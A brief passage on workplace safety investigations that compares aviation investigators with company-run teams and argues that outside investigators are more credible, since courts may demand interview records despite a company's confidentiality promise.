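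The promise works only to the extent that staff trust it. Aviation investigators work for a public authority, but the company's team answers to directors who may want someone to blame. An outside investigator would be more credible, especially after an injury, when a court may demand the interviews whatever the company has promised.
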